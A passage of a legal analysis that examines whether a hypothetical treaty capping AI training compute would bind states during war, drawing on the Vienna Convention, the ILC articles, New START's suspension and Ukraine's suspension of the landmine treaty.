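Article 61 applies when an object indispensable for carrying out a treaty permanently disappears, as when a river dries up. If the impossibility is temporary, a state may only suspend the treaty. It can't rely on an impossibility caused by its own breach. Zrilič cites a study that found the Second World War had made it impossible to perform labour treaties and to pay debts between governments. But states at the Vienna conference declined to extend the article to payments made impossible by serious financial difficulties.

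A missile strike that destroys a registered data centre, or fighting that closes a country's airspace and keeps inspectors from reaching its sites, could excuse a failure to provide access for as long as the obstacle lasts. Breaking off diplomatic relations would not normally be enough, because under Article 63 this affects a treaty only where it cannot be applied without such relations. A government that expelled the inspectors in breach of the treaty could not use their absence as an excuse.

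None of this affects the cap, because a duty to refrain from something is almost never impossible to perform. A state that has lost all its data centres still complies with the cap.

A government might instead argue that the inspection system was the indispensable object, and that the cap lost its basis when that system collapsed. Hungary made a similar argument about its joint investment in the Danube dams. The judges did not decide whether a legal arrangement can count as an "object", because Hungary had caused the problem by not doing its share of the work. Some commentators accept that it can. Even so, losing inspections would not make compliance impossible, because a state can keep its training runs small without them.

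Article 44 restricts partial suspension in nearly the same way as the ILC articles, so a state that formally invoked impossibility might have to suspend the cap along with the inspections. A careful adviser would recommend pleading *force majeure* instead, a defence in the law of state responsibility that excuses a failure to perform while the treaty stays fully in force.

### Material breach

The enemy's cheating is a much better ground for leaving the treaty. Article 60 defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A training run above the cap would qualify, and an unjustified refusal to admit inspectors probably would too.

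Suppose inspectors proved that China had breached the treaty's cap by training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The other parties could unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with China alone or for everyone. If the breach specially affected the United States, it could suspend the treaty in its relations with China. That would not help with the cap, because a state cannot exceed it towards only one country. But Article 60 also lets any other party suspend a treaty with respect to itself if one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, because a state that rearms in response to a violation also breaks its promise to everyone else.

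The compute cap fits that description well, which makes it fragile. One proven breach would entitle every party to suspend the treaty, whether or not it was at war, and several might start large training runs within days. The same article gives priority to the treaty's own provisions on breach, so drafters could replace this rule with a narrower response.

A belligerent would also have to be right about the breach. Once inspectors have left, it may have only intelligence reports, and if those are wrong, its own larger model is the first material breach. It cannot act before the breach occurs, either. Hungary had complained that Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the Danube, but the judges held that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia diverted the water in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. By that reasoning, an enemy that builds and registers a huge chip cluster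 has not yet broken the cap, even if it could do so within hours.

In scenario B, the attacker has no treaty duties to breach. Hollis makes the same point about Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty. The victim would need another lawful way out of the treaty, however large the attacker's models were.

### Procedure and the case of New START

Article 65 requires a state relying on any of these grounds to tell the other parties what it intends to do and why. They normally have at least three months to object, though the period can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which a government at war would claim. If a party objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach one within 12 months, Article 66 lets either side start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. This would not help much between the main AI powers, since the United States is outside the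 Convention and China rejected Article 66 when it joined.

Courts disagree about how much of this procedure is customary law. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice called Hungary's termination, on six days' notice, premature. In *Racke*, the European Court of Justice held that the specific steps in Article 65 were not custom and excused the Community from following them. An American adviser could therefore deny that the three-month period applied, but would be unwise to recommend giving no notice.

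Russia tested these rules in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, when it suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The 2010 treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. According to Caroline Zisette's *Treaties in Limbo*, in the Fordham International Law Journal, Russia refused inspections, stopped exchanging data and sending notifications, and declined to convene the treaty's consultative commission. Both governments continued to recognise the numerical limits.

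Russia justified the suspension mainly by broader security concerns and American policy outside the treaty. These fit Article 62 poorly, because worsened political conditions were not enough in the Danube case and Russia's own invasion had caused much of the deterioration. American aid to Ukraine did not violate New START, so it was not a material breach. Russia had a better argument in its old complaint that the United States had not properly converted some of the bombers and submarine launch tubes that the United States no longer counted. But Russia would have had to prove a serious violation, and it stopped cooperating without waiting for the Article 65 procedure. It could have withdrawn lawfully on three months' notice, but that would also have freed the United States from the limits.

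The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to press another state to resume compliance. It did not claim that Russia's breach had released it from the warhead limits.

Countermeasures would suit the AI register much better than the cap, because they should be reversible as far as possible and may be directed only at the state that broke the rules. The United States could withhold its register data from China and hand it over later. Training a model larger than the cap allows would be hard to reverse, and would also breach the United States' duty to Brazil and Japan.

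Even during a lawful suspension, Article 72 forbids acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Destroying the chip register would clearly violate this rule. A tribunal might hesitate to apply the rule to a large training run, since the suspension would have lifted the ban on such runs. But the other parties could argue that keeping the resulting model made a return to the old cap pointless.

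Russia never resumed inspections, and New START expired in February 2026. Zisette argues that future treaties need clearer rules on how long a suspension may last and which duties it may cover, and that some basic verification should continue during disputes. An AI agreement would need those rules more, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to measure how much computation a training run has used. The model agreement also has no end date, so a suspension like Russia's could continue indefinitely.

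## Testing a claim of self-defence

A state under attack can also argue that its right to self-defence under the UN Charter allows it to exceed the cap on training compute. This argument matters most in scenario B, where the attacker never joined the agreement and so cannot have breached it.

Article 14 of the ILC articles turns this argument into a rule. A state exercising its Charter right of self-defence, alone or with allies, may suspend the operation of all or part of a treaty "insofar as that operation is incompatible with the exercise of that right". It may not terminate the treaty, and the rule does not cover civil wars.

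The International Law Commission wanted to stop an aggressor from breaking the ban on force and then holding its victim to every other rule. Brownlie had doubted the need for an article on this, apparently because war does not automatically end a treaty, whoever started the fighting. In 2007 another member replied that treaties do not always continue, and gave self-defence as an example, according to the Commission's *Summary records of the first part of the fifty-ninth session*.

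It is unclear whether Article 14 reflects customary law. Caflisch expected little controversy over most provisions outside the core articles, since they came from neighbouring fields such as the law on the use of force. But Paddeu, in *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness* (2015), writes that lawyers do not regard the 2011 articles as custom. There is also little state practice. When Ukraine ended its friendship treaty with Russia in 2018, it blamed Russia's aggression but cited material breach as its legal ground. Zrilič found in 2022 that no state had yet cited the war in Ukraine itself as a ground for suspending a treaty, and that states often avoid naming any ground.

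### Provisions made for war

The right in Article 14 does not override treaty provisions designed to apply in armed conflict. The Commission gives the Geneva Conventions as an example, so a state defending itself owes prisoners the same treatment as the aggressor does. A compute cap with the express words "including armed conflict" should be protected in the same way, but the model agreement's cap is not.

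The commentary also makes Article 14 subject to Articles 6 and 7, which help determine whether a treaty survives a war. Read broadly, this would give the victim almost nothing, because it could suspend only treaties that it could already suspend because of the war. It makes more sense to read the commentary narrowly, so that a victim may suspend treaties that would normally survive, except those written for war, which still bind everyone. On that reading, even a tribunal that classed the cap as a law-making treaty could allow an attacked state to suspend it.

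### The victim's case in scenario B

The victim must first be acting in lawful self-defence. Buchan's *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence* (2023) sets out the usual conditions: an armed attack has occurred, the response is necessary and proportionate, and the state reports it to the Security Council. The right lasts until the Council takes the measures needed to restore peace. A non-party that only trains a very large model has not carried out an armed attack, however alarming the model is. In scenario B, the non-party has also sent troops or missiles, so the victim meets this first test.

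The state must then show that obeying the cap is incompatible with its defence. The Commission did not define "incompatible". A lenient arbitrator might find it enough that the cap makes defence harder, while a strict one would ask whether the state can defend itself and still comply. The word "insofar" favours the strict reading because it limits the suspension to what the defence requires.

A government claiming self-defence would then have to name a specific task, such as finding flaws in its power grid's software before the attacker does, and show that the models it may lawfully use cannot do it. That would be difficult, because the government can still run older models that were already above the cap, or use a larger model trained by a friendly country outside the agreement.

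The government would also have to justify the size of the new model. If a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, Article 14 does not excuse one of 10²⁶. But a model's abilities are hard to predict from its size, so neither the government nor its critics could prove in advance how large a run was needed.

Timing could also defeat the claim. Even if the training run takes only days, the victim's forces still have to test the model and connect it to their systems. If the war is likely to end first, the model would probably not help repel the attack. Because the right to suspend depends on self-defence, a lasting ceasefire during the run would probably require the state to stop training. Article 14 does not require it to delete a finished model.

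The register is an easier case. If reports to the monitoring body could reach the attacker and guide its missiles, the victim has a direct military reason to withhold the locations of its data centres. Article 14 expressly allows partial suspension, so the victim could withhold those locations while still observing the cap.

All of this assumes that the victim can use Article 14 against states that have done it no harm. The text refers to any treaty to which the victim is a party. The Commission was thinking mainly of treaties between victim and aggressor, but it did not exclude treaties with third states, which it thought "perhaps less likely" to raise the problem. Its main reason for the rule fits scenario B badly because, unlike Brazil and Japan, an attacker outside the agreement has no right to demand compliance with the cap.

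The victim's position has some older support. Paddeu notes that in 1959 Gerald Fitzmaurice, then the Commission's rapporteur on treaties, drafted a self-defence excuse that applied only to duties owed to third states. The Commission never discussed it. An adviser could therefore say that the victim could arguably suspend the treaty towards the other parties, but should expect objections. Article 14 leaves the rules on notice, objections and peaceful settlement in place.

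The victim's allies might make the same claim, because the article covers collective self-defence. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the attacked state must have asked for help. If that state asked a dozen allies, each could argue that it needed a larger model, so one attack on a small country could loosen the cap across a whole alliance.

### An excuse that leaves the treaty in force

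Article 21 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility also protects a state acting in self-defence, but it does not suspend the treaty. Like *force majeure*, it excuses a breach, provided the conduct is a lawful measure of self-defence. The state must comply again once the excuse no longer applies.

The United States relied on this rule in the *Oil Platforms* case, after its navy attacked Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. Iran complained that the attacks breached a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce. Both governments agreed that lawful self-defence would have justified the breach, but the International Court of Justice decided the point under the treaty's own security exception and did not address Article 21.

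Paddeu argues that Article 21 excuses only the side effects of defensive force, such as the disruption of trade by an air strike. Self-defence is an exception to the ban on force, so it can justify only force and the breaches that force causes. Training a model is not a use of force, so a state that exceeded the cap would need another justification.

Buchan regards self-defence as a general right that covers any measure necessary to repel an attack. He traces this right to a time when states claimed the freedom to break almost any rule to preserve themselves. He warns that allowing only forcible responses would push victims towards violence when milder steps might work. By that reasoning, it would be odd if a state could bomb the attacker's data centres but not train a model to protect its own networks.

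After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, several of Britain's partners banned Argentine imports. Buchan says certain states justified their sanctions as collective self-defence. Paddeu had concluded eight years earlier that none of the partners invoked self-defence for the bans, although a Canadian minister came close. West Germany also suspended an aviation agreement with Argentina, but relied on a right of suspension in the agreement itself.

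Buchan acknowledges that the prevailing view is against him. Even if he is right, Article 21 mainly excuses breaches towards the attacker and leaves open whether it excuses breaches towards states at peace. In scenario B the victim owes the cap only to states at peace, so Article 14 is the better argument there.

| | Article 14 (2011, treaties) | Article 21 (2001, state responsibility) |
|---|---|---|
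| Effect | Suspends the duty | Excuses the breach while the duty remains |
| Conduct covered | Any departure from a treaty that self-defence requires | On the prevailing view, only force and its side effects |
| Towards states at peace | Arguable | Left open |
| Duties it cannot touch | Provisions designed for armed conflict | Duties of "total restraint", such as humanitarian law |

The phrase "total restraint" comes from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which doubted that environmental treaties were meant to deprive states of their right to self-defence.

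### Who names the aggressor?

Under Article 15, a state that commits aggression may not suspend, terminate or withdraw from a treaty because of the resulting war if it would benefit from doing so. Being able to train a larger AI model would usually be a benefit. The bar applies only to that war, so the state is not treated as an aggressor in later conflicts. It also covers only steps taken because of the fighting, so an aggressor could argue that it could still use the model agreement's ordinary withdrawal clause, with 12 months' notice.

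Scenario A shows how hard Article 14 would be to apply. Suppose China blockades Taiwan and the American navy tries to break through. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of another state's ports. China would answer that Taiwan is Chinese territory and that the first American shot was the real armed attack. The United States would claim to be defending Taiwan, but Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to attacks on UN members, and Taiwan is neither a member nor recognised by Washington as a state. Each side would call the other the aggressor and invoke Article 14.

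The Commission describes a two-stage procedure for such disputes. In the first stage, the attacked state names the aggressor, which loses the right to suspend the treaty for its own benefit. The accused state can still give notice, arguing that it committed no aggression or that its opponent did. The matter stays "in limbo" until the second stage, when the Security Council decides. If the Council clears the accused state, the ordinary tests in the ILC articles apply to its notice. If the Council confirms the aggression and the state benefits from the suspension, the notice has no effect unless the treaty has its own rule. A judge or arbitrator may assess the benefit instead of the Council.

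The commentary is less clear about what an accused state may do while it waits. According to one paragraph, without a finding by the Council, the state may act under Article 4 and the articles that follow. Under the next, it may no longer claim a right to suspend once its victim has called it the aggressor. Caflisch wrote that the application of Article 15 remains suspended until the Council decides, and the accused state's lawyers would cite him to justify starting the training run.

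The Council may never decide, because any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a finding of aggression. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and claimed self-defence under Article 51. The next day it vetoed a draft resolution deploring its aggression, which eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported. The General Assembly condemned the aggression on 2 March by 141 votes to five. An arbitrator might treat that vote as strong evidence, but the commentary calls for a decision by the Council.

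The Security Council avoids the word "aggression" even when nobody uses a veto. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council found a breach of international peace and security and demanded that Iraq withdraw, but made no formal finding of aggression.

Under Article 16, the ILC articles do not affect the Council's decisions, and Article 103 of the Charter gives binding decisions priority over other treaties. The Council could therefore order every belligerent to respect the compute cap, or release a victim of aggression from it. Either decision would require all five permanent members to agree or abstain. Article 15 is therefore most likely to restrain an aggressor that has no veto and no permanent member to protect it.

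### The case for and against the exception

The case for Article 14 is that it is fair to the victim. Without it, the victim in scenario B would have to keep a promise made to states that may not be helping it. A country with a dangerous neighbour outside the agreement might refuse to sign unless it could suspend the cap after an attack.

In practice, the exception would help the strongest states most. Under the assumptions behind the registration threshold, an attacked state with 1,000 H100 chips would need nearly four months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than three years to complete one of 10²⁶. A state with 100,000 chips would need a little over a day for the first and about twelve days for the second. Suspending the cap during a short war would therefore do little for the small countries that most need protection, but it could let a great power build the kind of system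 the agreement is meant to prevent.

A great power is also the hardest state to challenge, because it can decide for itself that it is under attack and veto any finding that it is not. If a tribunal rejected the claim years later, it might order the state to delete the model, but by then units across its armed forces could be using copies.

The strict reading of Article 14 would answer much of this objection, because few states could prove that they needed to exceed the cap. But no one would apply that test before the training run. Drafters could do more for a small state under attack with a safe-harbour clause that lists in advance what an attacked state may do, such as hiding the locations of its chips.

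## Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty as a test case

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has produced something close to scenario B for landmines. Ukraine belongs to the 1997 landmine treaty, formally the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, and Russia never joined. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has both wartime clauses that the model agreement lacks. One makes the ban apply "under any circumstances", and the other delays withdrawal during war. The dispute over the suspension is therefore some evidence of how much such clauses achieve.

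### From stockpile to suspension

The treaty took effect for Ukraine on 1 June 2006, when the country reported about 6.4 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. It had four years to destroy them and missed the deadline. The stockpile was still 5.9 million in 2013. It shrank much faster after Russia's aggression began, from 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020. The figures from 2013 onward come from the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), by Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two legal officers at Ukraine's defence ministry.

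During those years Russia and the armed groups it backed were laying mines in Ukraine. In 2016 and 2018 Ukraine wrote to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, asking for a solution for parties attacked by a state outside the treaty. According to Zavorotko and Plotnikov, nobody reacted.

Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic count 580 casualties from landmine use in Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine told the treaty's other parties that it would destroy its remaining mines only after the fighting had stopped and it had recovered its territory.

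Ukraine had itself been accused of violating the treaty well before it claimed a right to suspend it. Its forces reportedly fired mines by rocket into the area around Izium in 2022, while Russian troops held the city, and its government promised in 2023 to investigate. In November and December 2024 the United States announced two transfers of self-destructing antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), a survey of mine clearance, treats Ukraine's acquisition of these mines as a serious violation.

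On 29 June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the treaty. A withdrawal could not have taken effect until the war ended, and the foreign ministry chose suspension instead. Parliament passed the suspension law on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting for it. The law came into force on 17 July, and Ukraine notified the UN the next day. The one-sentence notification cites the Vienna Convention but does not name an article or describe any change of circumstances.

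### The parties respond

Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected on 17 October, the deadline given by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic. Norway objected three days later and Colombia in December, while Ireland objected directly to Ukraine. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) also lists communications or statements from France, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom. In total, ten of the more than 160 parties objected or issued communications or statements.

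The parties met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025. Ukraine is not on the list of states that took part. The parties affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations", called on Ukraine to engage further "as a State Party", and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. In the paragraphs on suspension, they do not accuse Ukraine of using mines.

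Even this took "challenging negotiations", according to *States Parties Affirm* by Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and had lobbied for the finding. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's summary of the meeting, New Zealand spoke for itself and four Latin American states after the meeting adopted its report, recording their concern that the text left out points raised by a majority of the parties that had spoken.

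Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued two months earlier that such a meeting has no power to rule on violations, and that Ukraine was unlikely to treat its opinion as authoritative. They are right that the meeting is not a court, but Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of a later agreement between the parties about its meaning. A tribunal would probably give the finding considerable weight, though less than if Ukraine had attended and accepted it.

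### Reported use and production

The finding seems to have changed little in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026), delivered in June, cited indications from several sources that Ukraine had continued to use antipersonnel mines since 2024. Public material, including Ukrainian military units' social media, suggested that people and organisations in Ukraine were also making them. Ukraine had not filed its annual report, so the other parties had no current figure for its stockpile. Ukraine had also given no update on the Izium investigation.

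Sources disagree about how much Ukraine has used mines. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*, its 2026 assessment, accuses the country of committing the most serious violations in the treaty's history by using, producing and stockpiling mines, and urges it to stop acquiring them by any method, including 3D printing. It also stresses that Russia has used mines on a far greater scale. Human Rights Watch says the scale of Ukraine's use is unclear and that the reports, "if confirmed", would show clear violations. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign that helped bring about the treaty, is similarly cautious. Zavorotko and Plotnikov wrote in October 2025 that they had no information about any use by Ukraine. The public evidence seems to support the cautious wording, but by late 2026 a flat denial would be hard to sustain.

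As of August 2026, Ukraine had not given notice of withdrawal. The parties had scheduled their next meeting for 30 November to 4 December.

### Ukraine's argument

Ukraine relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that the outbreak of a war would not be enough, so Ukraine needs to show a deeper change. They say Roosevelt's 1941 suspension of the Load Line Convention hardly helps, because that convention limited how heavily ships could be loaded, while the landmine treaty was written for armed conflict.

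It offers three. The first is more than ten years of aggression by a state that can use mines freely against a state that has given them up. The two officers say the treaty's drafters did not foresee this and its institutions failed to deal with it. The second is the collapse of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom assured Ukraine that they would not use force against it. Ukraine says it relied on those assurances when it joined the landmine treaty. The third is a threat to national survival. The note accompanying the bill accuses Russia's leaders of intending to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation.

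Ukraine also presents suspension as more loyal to the treaty than withdrawal. The same note explains that the country shares the treaty's principles and intends to comply again once the military threat has passed, so withdrawing would make little sense. Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that Ukrainians watched an offensive stall in Russian minefields, so they do not believe campaigners who call mines useless. The officers also argue that any land Russia takes will be full of unrecorded mines anyway, so using Ukrainian mines is common sense if they can stop the advance. They do not settle whether any of this satisfies Article 62.

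The Budapest argument has a weakness that matters for any treaty with many members. Article 62 applies only if the circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the consent of *the parties*, and it is hard to believe that Brazil or Japan gave up landmines because of promises made to Ukraine. Ukraine also kept destroying mines for years after the assurances failed in 2014. An opponent could argue that Ukraine thereby accepted that the treaty still applied, although Ukraine could reasonably point to the warnings of 2016 and 2018 in reply.

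### The reply

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue from the treaty's text that Ukraine knew when it ratified that the bans applied in every war, regardless of who started it or how severe it was, and that the treaty allowed no reservations. Ukraine may not have imagined a war on this scale, they argue, but it could have foreseen some war. The treaty does not mention suspension, but they do not accept that this omission permits it, because the withdrawal clause keeps a state bound while it is at war.

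Switzerland took the same position in its objection. It condemned Russia's invasion and use of mines "in the strongest possible terms". It concluded that suspending the treaty during a conflict was incompatible with both the treaty and the Vienna Convention, and that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect.

Before Ukraine had settled on suspension, the American treaty lawyer Duncan Hollis, writing for the Lieber Institute, ruled out another legal defence, necessity. Under the law of state responsibility, a state can sometimes plead that breaking a duty was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the duty itself excludes it, and Hollis thinks the landmine treaty's phrase "never under any circumstances" does that. The model agreement's cap has no such wording, so a party fighting for its survival could at least try the plea.

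Human Rights Watch and the clinic are less convincing on Article 73, under which the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities. They infer, with support from a leading commentary, that states at war cannot invoke Article 62, the change-of-circumstances rule. But Article 73 only leaves that question open. If the Convention does not cover it, customary law does, and the ILC articles preserve a warring state's ordinary grounds for suspension. The two organisations also urged governments to object under Article 65 of the same Convention, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that Article 62 no longer applies.

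### Kolb's middle position

Robert Kolb, a Geneva professor of international law who once worked for the Red Cross, reviews the dispute in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He concludes, with one reservation, that the treaty still binds Ukraine.

Kolb is willing to read a right of suspension into the withdrawal clause, reasoning that a state allowed to leave the treaty permanently may also suspend it. But the suspension must then meet the conditions for withdrawal, including the delay until the conflict ends. On this view Ukraine's notice is valid but takes effect only after the war, when the government would have no use for it. Switzerland thought the notice had no effect at all, but on either view it has no effect during the war.

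He then goes through the Vienna Convention's general grounds for suspending a treaty. Even if Russia had been a party, its breach would probably not release Ukraine, because Article 60 protects provisions in humanitarian treaties that safeguard people. Nothing makes it impossible for Ukraine to obey the ban. That leaves Article 62, whose conditions he considers hard to meet.

Kolb still declines to rule it out, because Ukraine may have consented on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight a mine-using enemy without mines of its own. He also corrects the test that Human Rights Watch and the clinic apply, which is whether Ukraine could have foreseen such a war. The correct test requires proof that the parties actually foresaw it. Hollis and Mine Action Review think the treaty's drafters did. Their answer is strong on war in general, but weaker against the narrower claim that nobody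 foresaw a long invasion by a state outside the treaty using mines on a huge scale.

Kolb's other doubt is about the type of treaty. States make humanitarian law for wartime, so war cannot be an unforeseen change for it. But the landmine treaty is mainly a disarmament treaty, and only its ban on *using* mines clearly belongs to humanitarian law, so the bans on making and storing them might be easier to suspend. Even if its argument succeeded, Ukraine could not suspend any part of the treaty just by announcing it, because it would first have to consult the other parties.

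### Who could enforce the answer?

Hollis expected from the start that Ukraine would break the law and that the other parties would largely tolerate it. Campaign groups can protest but cannot impose legal consequences. Russia is outside the treaty and uses mines itself. The other parties probably have standing to complain, because Ukraine owes each of them compliance with the ban, and could in theory take countermeasures. But the treaty refers disputes to the meeting of its parties and names no court, and few governments want to punish a country fighting off an invasion. Hollis predicted that the parties would try to draw Ukraine back into discussion, and they did so at their December meeting.

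He thought toleration would be easier if Ukraine used mines that deactivate after a set time, which were not widely available in 1997. The American mines were roughly of this kind.

### Five neighbours leave in peacetime

Five of Russia's other neighbours avoided all these arguments by leaving before they were at war.

| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
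| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Countries at the December meeting regretted the withdrawals but accepted that the five were exercising a right under the treaty. The five promised to keep respecting humanitarian law and supporting mine clearance.

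If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025 and the fighting had lasted past 27 December, Estonia would have been in Ukraine's position, with a notice that could not take effect until the war ended.

Fear of Russia did not lead every state to the same decision. Norway also borders Russia but has kept its commitment to the treaty. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, a decision Norwegian People's Aid welcomed in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026).

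### A compute cap in the same position

The other parties agreed on the legal answer within five months of Ukraine's notice, largely because the treaty's text was so clear. Under the model agreement, they would have had to argue about its subject matter, the intensity of the war and which category of treaty it belonged to. This is a good reason for drafters to include both wartime clauses.

The clauses did much less to secure compliance. Reports of Ukrainian mine use began before the suspension and continued after the parties rejected it. The treaty had some influence on Ukraine, which destroyed more than two million mines between 2015 and 2020 while part of its territory was under occupation, but that influence weakened once the government thought the country might not survive. A breach of the compute cap would also be harder to detect than mine use, because soldiers post pictures of mines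 online, while a defence ministry training a model in its own data centre would leave no similar public evidence.

Some of the landmine treaty's legal strength would not carry over to a cap on AI training either. Hollis and Kolb both argue that the treaty's humanitarian character rules out suspending it in response to an enemy's breach, and Kolb thinks Article 62 is least likely to release a state from the ban on use. A cap on training does not ban use and protects people only indirectly, so it most resembles the part of the landmine treaty that Kolb thinks a state might be able to suspend.

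The hardest case for both the landmine treaty and an AI agreement is an attacker that hasn't joined. Ukraine raised this problem six years before the full-scale invasion and got no answer, which later helped it argue that the treaty had failed it. A party to an AI agreement should get a better response if it reports that a hostile outsider is training models above the cap. Other governments might also be less forgiving of a party that suspends an AI agreement than they have been of Ukraine, because Ukrainian mines mostly endanger people in Ukraine, while a model above the cap could endanger every party. That danger would also give the stronger parties an excuse to build such a model themselves.

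Early withdrawals could damage an AI agreement more than they have damaged the landmine treaty, which still has 162 parties. The agreement would lose little if a country with few advanced chips left, but the cap could not last long without the United States or China. If withdrawal required 12 months' notice and war delayed it further, each would have to give notice a year before a war it could not predict in order to be free of the cap when the war began. A cautious government might give notice at the first serious crisis over Taiwan, since the Vienna Convention lets it revoke the notice if the crisis passes, and the other would probably follow within days.

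## What the Nuclear Weapons opinion and environmental law say about peacetime treaties

The landmine treaty's wartime clauses settled most of the legal argument with Ukraine. Most environmental treaties have no such clauses, so they are closer to the model agreement. The leading authority on them is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion that isn't binding but that lawyers treat as a weighty account of the law. The judges had to decide how far treaties made with peacetime in mind restrain a state at war.

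### The General Assembly's question

The case began with a campaign by groups of doctors, lawyers and peace activists, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The World Health Organization put a question to the Court in 1993. In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked more broadly whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Court refused the WHO's request because the legality of weapons was outside the agency's work, but it answered the General Assembly's question. Twenty-eight states filed written statements, including every declared nuclear power except China.

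Some states that considered nuclear weapons illegal relied on human rights and environmental treaties that never mention such weapons. Their opponents replied that governments had written those treaties for peacetime.

### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, forbids arbitrary killing. In paragraph 25 the Court held that the Covenant still protects people in wartime. In a national emergency, a state may derogate from (temporarily limit) some of the Covenant's provisions, but not the right to life.

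The Covenant does not define "arbitrarily". The judges held that in hostilities, humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary, because it is the *lex specialis*, the more specific law. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in a lawful attack therefore does not breach the Covenant. The Court has reworked the relationship between the Covenant and humanitarian law in later cases.

Paragraph 25 helps a state defending the compute cap to show that a treaty can continue to apply in war even if it isn't about war. The second half of the reasoning, which uses humanitarian law to interpret the treaty's terms, is harder to apply to the cap. Humanitarian law could supply a wartime meaning for "arbitrarily" because the word is open to interpretation, but 10²⁴ FLOP is a precise figure, and humanitarian law has no rule on the size of a training run. A belligerent could not use paragraph 25 to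 argue that the cap rises in wartime.

In its 2011 commentary, the International Law Commission also inferred from the Covenant that a clause letting states derogate from a treaty "in time of war" is evidence that war alone does not suspend the treaty. A limited emergency clause in an AI agreement could therefore strengthen the case that everything outside the clause continues.

### "Total restraint"

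The environmental argument is in paragraphs 27 to 33. The states opposed to nuclear weapons cited two treaties that plainly apply in war. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits methods of warfare expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. A convention negotiated in 1976 prohibits the hostile use of environmental modification techniques. The states also cited the general principle, in the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and the Rio Declaration of 1992, that a state must not let activities under its control damage the environment of others.

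Other states answered that they had not joined the Protocol, or had reserved their position on that rule. They also argued that environmental treaties applied mainly in peacetime, and that reading a ban on nuclear weapons into them now would damage confidence in international negotiations. AI negotiators should expect the same complaint, since a government will be less willing to sign a treaty if it fears that judges will later read wartime duties into a text that contains none.

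The Court asked whether the obligations in environmental treaties "were intended to be obligations of total restraint during military conflict", and declined to say whether the treaties apply during armed conflict. It thought the obligations were not intended that way, because the treaties could not have been meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence. But it added that states must take the environment into account when they assess what is necessary and proportionate in pursuing legitimate military objectives. The judges reached this answer without examining any treaty's negotiating record.

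Lawyers can read the passage in two ways. On one reading, a state acting in self-defence may disregard environmental treaties, and the environment matters only as a factor in applying humanitarian law, which is how the Court describes it in paragraph 33. On the other reading, the treaties continue to apply and help determine what is necessary and proportionate. Paragraph 32 supports this second reading. The Court had said in a 1995 order about French nuclear tests that its decision left intact states' obligations to respect and protect the natural environment, and in paragraph 32 it applied that statement to the use of nuclear weapons in war.

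The second reading fits the wording better, because the Court rejected only *total* restraint. Both readings let a state depart from an environmental treaty when its defence really requires it, but they differ over how much the state has to justify. Neither helps an aggressor, because an aggressor is not exercising a right of self-defence.

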